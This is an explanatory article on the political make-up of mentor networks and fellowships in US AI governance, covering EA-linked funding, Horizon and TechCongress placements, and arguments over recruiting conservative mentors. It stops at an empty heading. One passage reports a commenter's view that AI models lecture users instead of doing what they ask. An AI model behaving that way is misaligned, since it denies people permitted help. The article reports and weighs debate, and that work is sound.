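# The political and ideological make-up of mentor networks in AI governance

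## How newcomers enter AI governance and who mentors them

AI governance is research and practical work on the laws, standards, institutions and policies that steer how companies build AI and how people use it. Some people in the field write think tank reports on questions such as which countries may buy advanced AI chips or what tests a company should run before it releases a model. Others draft bills in Congress, write rules in government agencies or work on policy inside AI companies. Irwin's *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is staffing up?* (2026) describes two American bills that are examples of what this work can produce. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make leading developers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and the Kill Switch Act would require them to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models.

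People can enter AI governance without passing an exam, holding a licence or having a particular degree. *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, ranks research experience first among useful backgrounds, but also lists time in government and deep knowledge of a field such as administrative law. *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, from the think tank the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets no strict degree requirement for its Washington fellowship and welcomes promising undergraduates. Employers therefore have to rely mostly on work samples and recommendations from people they trust.

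Newcomers mostly come in through fellowships and personal contacts. 80,000 Hours recommends both, on the grounds that the research world is small and people often hear about jobs in conversation. Government depends on contacts even more. It "runs on networks", according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, and someone trying to enter a new part of Washington may well have 20 or 30 informal coffee meetings first. *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?* (2025), from TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in Congress, gives much the same advice, that relationships help people get in as much as study does. These organisations run or promote such programmes and have some interest in praising them, but the way they select and place people fits their advice.

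Newcomers to AI governance get topics to work on, feedback, introductions and references from a network of supervisors, advisers, speakers and alumni. Many of these mentors come from universities, the centre-left and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. People in and around the field disagree about whether these backgrounds matter.

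### What a mentor does

A mentor's influence starts with choosing whom to mentor. At the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with hubs in Washington and London, staff ask new fellows which projects and mentors they prefer and look for a match, but mentors make the final decision, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Applicants to MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley, apply to "streams" whose themes the mentors have already set.

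Programmes differ in how much say fellows have over their research question. Fellows on the IAPS research track scope a question with their supervisor in the first weeks, then take over the analysis and writing. By default, IAPS assigns fellows to work their supervisor already has under way, and it accepts only a few independent proposals in each cohort. GovAI fellows have more freedom. They spend two weeks exploring the policy landscape, then settle on their own proposal with their supervisor's input. Practice can vary just as much within a single programme. In the streams of MATS's *Policy and Governance* track, some mentors may assign a project, others offer a list or talk through the fellow's ideas, and at least one wants fellows to arrive with their own convictions but still requires sign-off before they start.

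One of those streams, McKenna Fitzgerald's, is a fair example of how this works. Fitzgerald, an AI policy specialist at the research organisation RAND, wants a stock of drafted and vetted policies ready for when an incident makes politicians willing to act. According to MATS's *McKenna Fitzgerald*, fellows either map the incidents that might prompt action or design the responses, and earlier fellows worked on AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-driven unemployment. Fitzgerald meets them for one to two hours a week and is open to other ideas. Fellows have real freedom, but they start from a theme and a theory of political change that the mentor chose.

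Mentors read the work as it progresses, and weekly meetings are standard. IAPS supervisors comment on research direction, methods and how to write for a policy audience. The mentors of one MATS stream expect written work every week so that they can critique it. People who have never written a memo for a congressional office learn from this feedback what a good one looks like.

Fellowships also introduce newcomers to people in the field. IAPS opens its fellowship with two weeks of briefings, roundtables and informal gatherings in Washington, and GovAI organises question-and-answer sessions with policy experts. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that helps people with technical expertise into policy jobs, goes further in its nine-month Career Accelerator. According to La Follette School's notice for students, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual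 Sept-May)* (2026), Horizon promises each participant a personal mentor, coaching on applications, direct referrals to hiring managers, and news of openings that employers have not publicly advertised, which equally able people outside the network might never hear about.

MATS asks every applicant for the contact details of two referees, and GovAI and Horizon also check references before they make offers. A newcomer who has never held a job in the field often has no better referee than the supervisor of a recent project, so one fellowship can help to secure the next. Some fellows stay where they trained. Dave Banerjee, for example, wrote a report at IAPS on protecting AI systems from tampering and is now a researcher there.

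The mentors are mostly researchers at think tanks and universities, with some former officials. Those IAPS features from its 2026 cohort include a lawyer who worked in the Senate and the White House, and a specialist in the computing power behind AI. ERA, another research fellowship, lists law professors, doctoral students and a retired American vice admiral in its *2024 Mentors*. Some mentors had only recently been fellows themselves. Jamie Bernardi finished a GovAI fellowship in 2024 and appears on ERA's list for the same year. Some people also mentor for more than one programme. Onni Aarne, the computing specialist at IAPS, had mentored for ERA in 2023.

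### The main kinds of programme

Research fellowships pay newcomers to spend roughly three months on a project under a supervisor. The largest, MATS, has had more than 500 researchers and over 100 mentors since late 2021, but much of its work is technical, and policy is only one of its seven tracks. ERA and IAPS also run fellowships, and GovAI runs them in London and Washington. The Washington cohorts are small, with 13 fellows in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026 (GovAI, 2026).

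Placement fellowships put people straight into policy jobs. Horizon trains its fellows part-time for about three months, helps them find a host among federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and pays them for up to two years while they work there. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists a base salary of $130,000 for a standard fellow. The host organisation directs the work, so a fellow's daily supervisor may be a Republican committee aide or a scholar at a liberal think tank. Past hosts include the Department of Commerce, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Companies also run placement fellowships, and Google's *Summer 2026 U.S. Host Organizations* includes the libertarian Cato Institute.

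Part-time courses serve people who already have policy jobs and want to learn about AI. GovAI runs a 12-week course for staff of the US government and think tanks, which takes five hours a week, mostly reading and evening sessions. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank in Washington, has an eight-week course for conservatives.

### Effective altruism and the money behind the route

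Effective altruism (EA) dates from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. They tried to estimate which causes save the most lives, or do the most good, per dollar. Many adherents came to think that advanced AI might destroy humanity and that reducing this risk was among the best uses of money and careers. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that most members of the movement lean left and that senior Pentagon officials attacked it by name in September 2026.

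The largest funders of this kind of work are a married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their foundation, Good Ventures, partnered with the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the partnership grew into a grant-making organisation, Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving researches causes and recommends grants, and Good Ventures is the largest funder that acts on its recommendations. The two organisations have given away more than $4 billion together, most of it outside AI. Coefficient Giving (2025) also reports raising over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. In a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, it said the new name did not change its relationship with the movement.

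Coefficient Giving (2025) picks causes by how many people a problem affects, how little money others spend on it, and how much a grant could change. AI looked strong on these criteria when the funder began supporting AI safety work in 2015. Companies benefit immediately from faster progress, while the risks are uncertain and fall largely on other people, so the market underfunds safety and governance. The funder pays for careers in Washington because government needs staff who understand the technology to fill that gap, and it had few.

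Remco Zwetsloot ran into that shortage in 2019 while hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. Good technical candidates were risky to hire because they had no policy experience, and he had hardly any programmes to send them to. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot says Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship on a trial basis. It gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. All 15 finalists in the first round found a placement, according to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, and the project then became Horizon, a separate nonprofit with launch grants from Open Philanthropy and some money from other sources.

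Coefficient Giving now supports several stages of the route into AI governance. It is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, where many people first read about careers in the field, and it has proposed projects for GovAI's fellows in London. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that it turns away donors who want particular policy outcomes, though critics dispute how independent of its donors this makes it.

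### The American right, and why the United States is the main case

"Right-of-centre" covers Americans who are conservative, Republican-aligned or libertarian-leaning, and on AI they do not agree with one another. Three groups matter most:

- The **tech right** are conservatives allied with the technology industry who favour fast AI development and little regulation.
- The **populist right** are conservatives who distrust large technology companies and worry about jobs, children, family and human dignity.
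- **National-security hawks** are officials and analysts who see AI chiefly as a contest with China. Some of them are Democrats.

The syllabus of the Foundation for American Innovation's Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship (the title uses the Trump administration's name for AI) has sessions on energy, chips and China, the labour market, and children and the family. These topics nearly match the main concerns of these groups. A mentor trusted by one group may be of little use with another.

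The dispute over mentors is sharpest in the United States because American decisions matter most and party affects who gets hired. The federal government has authority over the most prominent AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. GovAI, which long had no permanent staff in Washington, now plans to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens. Jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan, and 80,000 Hours warns that a past donation to one party can rule someone out for many jobs with the other. Congress also has few AI specialists. Irwin found no House member with a personal staffer who works only on AI until Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, began recruiting one in October 2026. Most of the specialists work for committees, and the majority party hires most of those.

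In Britain and the EU, most officials who work on AI keep their jobs when governments change, so a mentor's political party matters less and a small research network's closeness to the state matters more. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has proposed projects for GovAI fellows.

### Where the disagreement lies

Some people think the mentors lean too far left. They argue that newcomers pick up concerns, vocabulary and contacts that Republican offices distrust, and that the field should recruit many more conservatives to teach and advise them. Others think nonpartisan expertise is enough. They say a mentor's job is to teach sound analysis, and that choosing mentors by their politics would damage the neutrality that makes their advice useful. Critics of the funders see the network as a channel through which a few donors influence policy. They doubt that either side has found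 the real problem, because adding some Republicans would leave those donors in place.

These are partly differences of value, but they also rest on four questions of fact:

1. How lopsided is the pool of mentors, and why? If people with the right skills simply happen to lean left, the remedy differs from the one for a pool that funders or recruiters have narrowed.
2. How far do mentors shape a newcomer's contacts and framings? A framing is the way someone states a policy problem, which settles what counts as the harm, the evidence and the remedy. If newcomers keep their own framings, a mentor's politics matters much less.
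3. Who has had cross-party credibility since the change of administration in January 2025? That means which advisers both Republican and Democratic offices take seriously, and whether expertise alone has earned it.
4. What has the recruitment of conservative and national-security mentors achieved so far? It could have changed policy, or only opened doors, or done neither.

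## The view that mentors lean too far left and more conservatives are needed

Much of the case for recruiting conservatives comes from people who have tried to explain AI risk to Republicans. AE Studio, a software company that also researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), spent the months before the 2024 election pitching its ideas to Republican lawmakers in case Donald Trump won. After he won, it published *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read.

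### AE Studio's argument

AE Studio concluded that the field needs more "genuine conservatives" to explain AI to lawmakers. Trump and the Republicans were about to control the federal government during what AE Studio considered almost certainly a critical period for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Yet the field had almost nobody who shared their politics. In AE Studio's own survey, more than 98% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers identified as something other than conservative. The argument also rests on the premise that Republican policymakers listen to people they recognise as fellow conservatives.

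The post covers who talks to lawmakers and not how those people enter the field, but its argument extends easily to mentors. A network with hardly any conservative mentors will probably train few people whom Republican offices would see as their own.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about recognition, and the evidence for that premise is AE Studio's own testimony. Its staff say they met people from the House task force on AI, senior congressional aides and think tank researchers. They began with technical basics, such as how little anyone knows about what goes on inside a model, and added examples of poor security at leading AI companies and Chinese theft of their work. This consistently led to "oh shit, this seems like a big deal" moments, after which the policymakers began suggesting their own remedies. Some proposed more money for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body,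 and others wanted the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. Lawmakers also liked AE Studio's idea of an alignment research programme as large as the Manhattan Project.

It is hard to tell how strong this evidence is. The post names no lawmakers, doesn't give the number of meetings and cites no bill or budget that came out of them. No liberal researcher gave the same briefing to the same offices, so the results can't be compared. AE Studio also told Republicans that alignment would help America beat China and did not require slowing down, a welcome message that would have had some success whoever delivered it. And it was recommending public money for unconventional alignment research, which it does itself, according to a footnote in the post.

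In a follow-up three months later, *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025) again describes encouraging meetings on behalf of AE Studio and asks the field to treat "us conservatives as equal partners". But he attributes Washington's new interest in advanced AI mainly to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek and the announcement of Stargate, a huge American data centre project. If such events can move Republican opinion that much in a month, the choice of messenger may matter less than AE Studio's first post implied.

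### Ball's case that Republicans are better placed

AE Studio's optimism came partly from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who is sceptical of broad AI regulation. Many people in AI safety saw Trump's victory as a disaster, partly because he had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* (2024), Ball replied that Republicans were far better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously.

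Ball complains that Democrats use every policy to advance every cause they care about, a habit he calls "everything is everything" liberalism. His main example is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the federal standards agency NIST. One passage recommends that developers and corporate users of AI consult trade associations, environmental groups and affected communities, among others, about how to balance civil liberties, equity, the planet and the economy. State legislators then cited the framework in their bills, sometimes as a minimum standard. Ball thinks an agency with such a long list of concerns cannot concentrate on catastrophic risk. He also thinks the list led Republicans to see AI safety as a progressive cause, and that this is why some of them wanted to close the AI Safety Institute.

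Ball suspects the habit has structural causes. He draws on the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who describe the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups that each want concrete things from government, and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement. Ball thinks a Republican administration would have fewer groups to satisfy and, if persuaded that the risks deserved study, could "hire good technical talent and let them cook".

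Ball called his essay a description of an opportunity and declined to predict that anyone would take it, since the AI safety movement was "largely mood affiliated with the left" and would have to compromise. Events since then count against the hopeful reading. By May 2026 the prevailing view in the White House was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Forlini reports that by September the administration was attacking effective altruism for spreading AI "doom". Someone who shares Ball's view can answer that the field never sent Republicans the people it should have sent, which may be true but is very hard to test.

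### Conservatives who disagree about what to do

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who is both a conservative and an effective altruist, spoke about AI risk to a different part of the right in September 2025, at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including many staff from the administration. Miller argued that artificial superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than all of humanity, would ruin five things his audience valued: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) gives the full text.

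Miller spent most of the talk on the last four because he finds that many people are unmoved by the prospect of extinction. Even if humanity survived, he said, machines would take every job, parents could no longer provide for their children and every family would live on welfare. He asked for a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development and a campaign to brand the people developing it as evil. By his own account, the talk went well. He got good questions, a lot of interest from conservative media and an interview with Joe Allen of *War Room*, the show hosted by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

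Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, made a more conventional appeal in *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, a 2025 column for the conservative site Townhall. He argued that conservatives had a duty to act because they were in power. He noted that they already distrusted large technology companies over censorship, and warned that AGI could help those companies and the government spy on citizens. He also invoked Ronald Reagan and the Soviet Union to argue for protection against enemies who might use AI to build biological weapons or attack power and water systems. In May 2026, Steinhauser and Bannon were among more than 60 Trump allies who asked the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release. Axios describes the request as a challenge to the White House's approach.

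These four want different things. AE Studio told Republicans that safety required no slowdown, and Ball wrote that catastrophic risk was a scientific concern and not a reason for strict regulation any time soon. Steinhauser wants government approval before release, and Miller wants a ban. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, found the wider right just as split at a forum in Texas. So a fellowship that sets out to recruit "a conservative mentor" still has much to decide, beginning with what the mentor is for. People who hold this view tend to conflate three purposes: communicating the field's message, making introductions for newcomers, and telling the field where it is wrong.

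### Conservatives as messengers

As messengers, conservatives would explain roughly what the field already believes to people who would not accept it from a liberal. One reader of AE Studio's post, a centrist who votes for conservatives and doubts most talk of AI doom, thought this would help. People resist an argument when they suspect that an opponent has hidden an agenda in it, and they worry less about this when the speaker is on their side. The right mentor for this job might be a former Republican press secretary or committee aide who can criticize a newcomer's memo bluntly and rehearse a briefing with them until it sounds natural. Such a mentor would not need a research record or have to disagree with the field's conclusions.

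The obvious danger is that adding conservatives becomes a pretence, with new speakers presenting the same conclusions. Conservatives may then feel that someone is selling them a product. Humans First, a campaign group, ran into this problem in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traces the group to a project at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with early funding from Open Philanthropy. In March the group brought left and right together in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who helped organise the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. Kremer said the cross-party version could not work because the two sides operate differently and "our lexicon is different".

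Other Trump supporters suspected deception. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, accused effective altruists of hiring Republicans as cover while the donors, staff and agenda stayed Democratic. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes a newsletter called The Dossier, wrote that "you can change the wrapper on a product" but not the ideology of an authentic movement. Kremer replied that Humans First had become independent before she joined, that it had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, and that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children.

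AE Studio anticipated this problem. It wanted conservatives who were not "kinda pretending to be", and it warned against feigned allegiance. That is good advice, but Humans First's experience suggests that sincerity is not enough. The Examiner's article contains no evidence that Kremer is insincere, yet her critics still attacked the group because of its origins. A mentor with genuine political convictions can likewise fail to reassure people who distrust the programme's donors.

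A sincere conservative can also get facts wrong or leave out unwelcome ones. The sharpest comment on AE Studio's post challenged its promise of a "negative alignment tax", the idea that making AI safer also makes it more capable. The commenter argued that techniques that improve today's products tell us little about whether much more powerful systems will behave well, and that policymakers should hear that safety may require a slowdown and serious regulation. Rosenblatt later listed ten papers in support of the negative alignment tax, including one on a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's mistakes, but the same objection applies to them. The commenter wrote that "Republicans are more flexible than reality", and thought it at least ten times likelier that they would come to accept a real tradeoff between safety and capability than that the tradeoff would disappear for the most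 dangerous systems. The objection seems right to the extent that a good messenger needs a colleague who knows the technical work and can veto a convenient claim.

### Conservatives as contacts

A newcomer who wants a job in a Republican office needs a mentor with contacts, someone who knows which offices are hiring and whose references those offices trust. A current or recent Republican staffer can provide these contacts without having a settled opinion about AI. However, it matters which part of the party the staffer comes from. Miller's speech got him interviews with populist media, while AE Studio's briefings got it meetings with congressional aides. Contacts also go out of date as staff change jobs and majorities change, so a programme has to keep replacing these mentors.

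Conservative mentors would also help with recruitment. In *Should we try harder to appeal to conservatives?*, a discussion on the effective altruism movement's forum, one participant observed that much outreach happens through loose social networks, and that people whose friends are all on the left will recruit more people on the left. The participant suggested presenting the movement's ideas to College Republicans and Christian groups, and pointed out that few of the problems 80,000 Hours ranks as most pressing belong naturally to either party.

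Some people in AI safety doubt that an alliance with national conservatives would bring much. Where the two groups agree, for example on antitrust action against technology companies, many Democrats agree too, so national conservatives would add only an occasional tie-breaking vote. National conservatives may also have less influence than their conference suggests. *The Tech–Trad Alliance* (Ehrett, 2026), published in a conservative journal, concludes that Big Tech controls Trump's coalition and has deceived social conservatives.

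The point about votes is weaker than it sounds, because a few votes often decide a bill in a closely divided Congress. It also leaves out the president. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the LessWrong writer garrison (2026) argues that Trump may be the one person whose agreement is both necessary and sufficient for a pause in frontier AI development, and that pressure from people with large audiences is the most likely way to persuade him. This is why garrison favours funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk.

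Ehrett's point is harder to answer. If the tech right and the national-security hawks have more power, a field that wants access should look for mentors among them, even though they share fewer of its aims. One commenter on AE Studio's post described how this could go wrong. Congress might fund a Manhattan Project for AI safety in good faith, but its director might turn out to be more hawkish than expected and spend the money on making AI more powerful.

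### Conservatives as critics

The most ambitious claim is that conservatives would change what the field concludes. *Dear Conservatives*, a 2026 essay in The Dossier, complains that the people who build AI and advise on it come from one "political bubble", with the same universities and cultural assumptions. The Dossier is the publication of Schachtel, who accused Humans First of repackaging the same message, so he objects only to conservatives in AI who promote somebody else's conclusions.

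Conservatives have already raised some objections that the field could use:

- **Whom AI should obey.** The centrist who commented on AE Studio's post asked why conservatives should favour alignment if it means aligning AI with left-leaning companies. To this reader, a model that lectures its user instead of doing as asked is itself misaligned, and alignment researchers barely notice.
- **Who should pay.** A conservative effective altruist in the forum discussion regards taxpayers' money as "semi-sacred" and would rather see private donors fund unusual causes. That cuts against AE Studio's own request for substantial federal funding.
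- **What an international agreement needs.** Another commenter on AE Studio's post, who was studying Cold War treaties, found that some proposals for global AI governance sound naive to both parties in Washington. Reagan signed arms control agreements with the Soviet Union, but a Republican today would want proof that a deal served American interests and that inspectors could verify it.

A visiting speaker can raise such points, but only a supervisor can make a newcomer deal with them for three months. Critics should therefore be among the mentors who choose topics and read drafts in research fellowships, and they need enough expertise to win some of the arguments. A conservative who disagrees with the field only about unrelated issues such as taxes could communicate its ideas well but would be a poor critic of them. Good critics would be just as useful under a Democratic president, because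 any bad assumptions would still need correcting.

The reaction to Miller's talk showed that real criticism is uncomfortable. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong commenter, had expected to approve of an attempt to find common ground with conservatives. He said the speech instead demonised everyone associated with building AI, including much of the AI safety community, and named rationalists, LessWrong's own community, among the people trying to replace religion. Sotala feared that sympathetic listeners would now discount the people who know most about technical safety and governance. Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough, so the main weapon was moral stigma, and that technical safety research was often cover for companies racing ahead.

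Both men have a point, because they are judging the speech for different purposes. Miller rejects a central part of the field's strategy, and a newcomer who had to answer him would learn something. But the speech probably did harm as a way to introduce conservatives to AI safety researchers.

### What it might cost on the left

Effective altruists have also asked whether courting conservatives would drive other people away. In the forum discussion, the commenter titotal argued that the movement's values belong to the liberal tradition and that ordinary conservatives will never find them attractive. Efforts to welcome the right therefore, in titotal's view, bring in odd figures, including people obsessed with race and IQ, who disgust many others. David Mathers added, as a guess without data, that much of the left already sees effective altruism as conservative or neoliberal, so more outreach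 to the right could lose left-wing recruits without gaining enough conservatives to replace them.

Titotal's description did not match several participants' experience. A libertarian wrote that the conservative effective altruists he or she knew donated generously to Africans, respected transgender people's pronouns and kept quiet about their politics until they knew someone well. If that is common, the movement has somewhat more conservatives than its members think, and could start by making it easier for those conservatives to speak up.

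A related worry is that any appeal to a political party will polarise the subject, as happened with masks during the pandemic. When a commenter raised this, AE Studio replied that polarisation had already begun, with the left attaching social causes to AI safety and the right coming to regard it as "woke". garrison doubts that partisan allies do much damage to a popular cause. When the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wingers applauded him while saying they still disliked him. Companies also routinely donate to both parties, which continue to accept the money.

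These examples concern how voters and politicians react to a popular position, so they don't address titotal's worry about whom people are willing to share a community with. But a fellowship can hire a former Republican aide to teach memo-writing, or a conservative lawyer to supervise two projects, without asking anybody to join a movement or change its values. Another participant in the forum discussion similarly argued that the cultural risks matter most when effective altruists are building their own community, and much less when an organisation needs conservative partners to make a particular project succeed.

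## The view that nonpartisan expertise is enough

Some people in the field would also gladly hire the former Republican aide, but only because the aide teaches memo-writing well. They think a mentor's private politics need not matter if a programme is run in a professional, nonpartisan way.

People who hold this view start from a shortage of technical expertise in government that both parties admit. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluator's profile that recommends Horizon to donors, reports that fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates enter government. It quotes President Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, on the government's lack of expertise, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who said Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Founders Pledge argues that better technical knowledge protects against both too much regulation and too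 little. Both a Republican who wants few rules and a Democrat who wants more need people with that knowledge, whether to spot damaging rules or to write ones that work.

Much of what newcomers have to learn is also craft that has little to do with party. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who now leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, gives an example in a May 2026 interview for *Launchpad*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's newsletter. When people from the AI community propose state laws, he warns them that a state attorney general might interpret "AI" differently from how they defined it. They ask why the official wouldn't read it the way everyone else does, and he answers that the official has different motives. Chilson has spent much of his career in right-of-centre offices, but a liberal who had worked for an attorney general could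 teach the same lesson.

### Horizon's rules and placements

Horizon, the placement fellowship that Open Philanthropy incubated, is the main example of a programme that tries to work this way. It says it does "not take or advance particular policy positions", does not screen applicants for ideology, and leaves a fellow's work entirely to the host organisation. These statements appear in a largely critical Washington Examiner article from November 2025, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

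Fellows decide which hosts to pursue, and most receive several offers, according to Binghamton University's notice for the 2027 cohort. Some of their work is far from the usual concerns of AI safety. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that one fellow had helped run the federal programme that gave out free home COVID tests.

The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported others at the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also taken fellows. The Examiner's count appears to be the latest public one by party. It conflicts with the idea that Horizon serves only Democrats, though Republican offices may have had more fellows partly because they had more jobs to fill. The count covers a small part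 of the programme, which had more than 100 fellows and alumni by July 2026.

### What the safeguards can guarantee

Horizon relies most on host control as a safeguard. An elected member or a senior official decides what the fellow works on and whether to use the result. Hosts' priorities can differ a great deal. TechCongress also puts technologists in Congress, and its *Where They're Serving* lists one 2026 fellow working on AI for national security under the Republican senator Eric Schmitt and another working on AI ethics and automation under the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

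However, the host takes over only after Horizon has chosen the fellow, trained them and made the introductions. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, the training covers "AI and biosecurity policy debates" as well as memo-writing and the workings of government. Whoever teaches those sessions has some influence over which arguments fellows hear first. Hosts may also struggle to check a fellow's advice, because they usually take a fellow to fill a gap in their own knowledge.

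Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill was meant to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it. Banks may well have wanted the bill anyway, since national-security hawks tend to favour export controls. As the host, he had the final say and was responsible for the bill, but outsiders can't tell from that who persuaded whom.

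Disclosure at least helps outsiders ask such questions. Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows, two of which mention work on export controls. Tax filings give some information about money, but they omit the original donor when a gift comes through a donor-advised fund, in which a donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and then recommends where it should go. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from those filings, lists gifts in 2024 of $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, both of which run such funds. The filings also contain nothing about what a programme's trainers and supervisors believe.

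TechCongress goes furthest in balancing placements between the parties. Its *Congressional Innovation Fellowship* advertised up to 20 places for 2026, ten in the offices of each party. It filled 15, with eight fellows placed with Democrats, six with Republicans, and one with the House Appropriations Committee, for which TechCongress does not name a party. The nearly even split means that both parties get help, but the fellows could be divided this way even if they all held the same opinions.

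Elections also make balance hard to maintain, because the majority party fills most of the committees' AI jobs. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. A programme that placed people wherever there was demand would probably now place more of them with Democrats, even if its own politics had not changed.

A programme with several kinds of donor can more easily refuse an improper request from one of them. TechCongress takes no corporate money, and none of its funders provides more than 25% of its budget. Horizon has depended more heavily on a single source. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon needed a wide range of funders to last. Its other early supporters included the Lonsdale Family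 Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. But even a strict cap does not guarantee a variety of outlooks, since four like-minded donors could each provide 25% of a programme's budget.

Ethics rules deal mainly with conflicts of interest. The Washington Examiner reports that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits such as Horizon pay the salaries of people who work in government. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still thinks it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. TechCongress says its standard of independence goes beyond the baseline congressional rules, so that its fellows avoid perceived conflicts as well as real ones. Rules like these can discourage a fellow from doing a donor's bidding, but they do much less to limit a mentor's influence, because a fellow who has sincerely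 come to share a mentor's opinions has no conflict to declare.

### Older nonpartisan fellowships

Nonpartisan fellowships in Congress are much older than AI governance. The American Political Science Association has run one since 1953, for political scientists, journalists and federal employees, among others. Over nine months, fellows complete an intensive orientation and then work on congressional staffs while attending seminars. Horizon uses much the same design.

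Horizon differs more from TechCongress in its choice of subjects. TechCongress's 2026 fellows have backgrounds as varied as defence technology and climate resilience, and one is helping the Appropriations Committee run its public proceedings more efficiently. Horizon concentrates on AI and biotechnology. Founders Pledge praises this as a focus on "the most consequential technologies", which is a judgement about what government should worry about. A programme can make that judgement without taking a position on any bill, but the judgement still influences which problems get expert staff.

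The older programmes are also not a fully independent comparison. Impala's page on Horizon's grant-making, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which runs a long-established fellowship for scientists in government.

### The case against choosing mentors by party

People who favour nonpartisan programmes can also argue that choosing mentors by party would make the field partisan. A fellowship with a fixed share of Republican mentors would have to ask candidates about their politics. Mentors hired as Republicans might feel they had to speak for the party, even when they disagreed with it or it had no settled position. Newcomers might then learn to ask which side an idea belongs to before asking whether it is right.

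This would be a loss, because AI policy does not yet divide neatly by party. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reports on a letter in which House members of both parties urged Congress to act before "true catastrophes occur". Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Incident Reporting Act, told Irwin he was looking at a bill from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, that borrows from his proposals. Banks's office worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China.

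Fellowships may help such alliances form. In testimony to the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress (2021), TechCongress said that its fellows were ideologically diverse and that their shared training led to working relationships across party lines. TechCongress was describing its own success, but the mechanism is plausible, since two aides who went through orientation together can call each other even when their bosses rarely speak.

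The argument works well against quotas but less well against a wider search for mentors. A programme can look for conservative speakers and partners without asking anyone how they vote, and Horizon already does. In August 2026 it ran a three-day workshop in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation, the right-of-centre think tank. Chilson was a featured speaker, and the topics included export controls, free speech and child protection online. Harvard University's *Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation* (2026), a notice for students, says people who attended the previous year's workshop now work at or with the White House science office, the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, another right-of-centre think tank. Some of them might have done so without the workshop. Still, Horizon evidently thinks a politically broader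 group of speakers is worth having, which is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of the view that mentors' politics don't matter.

### Balanced placements and one-sided pools

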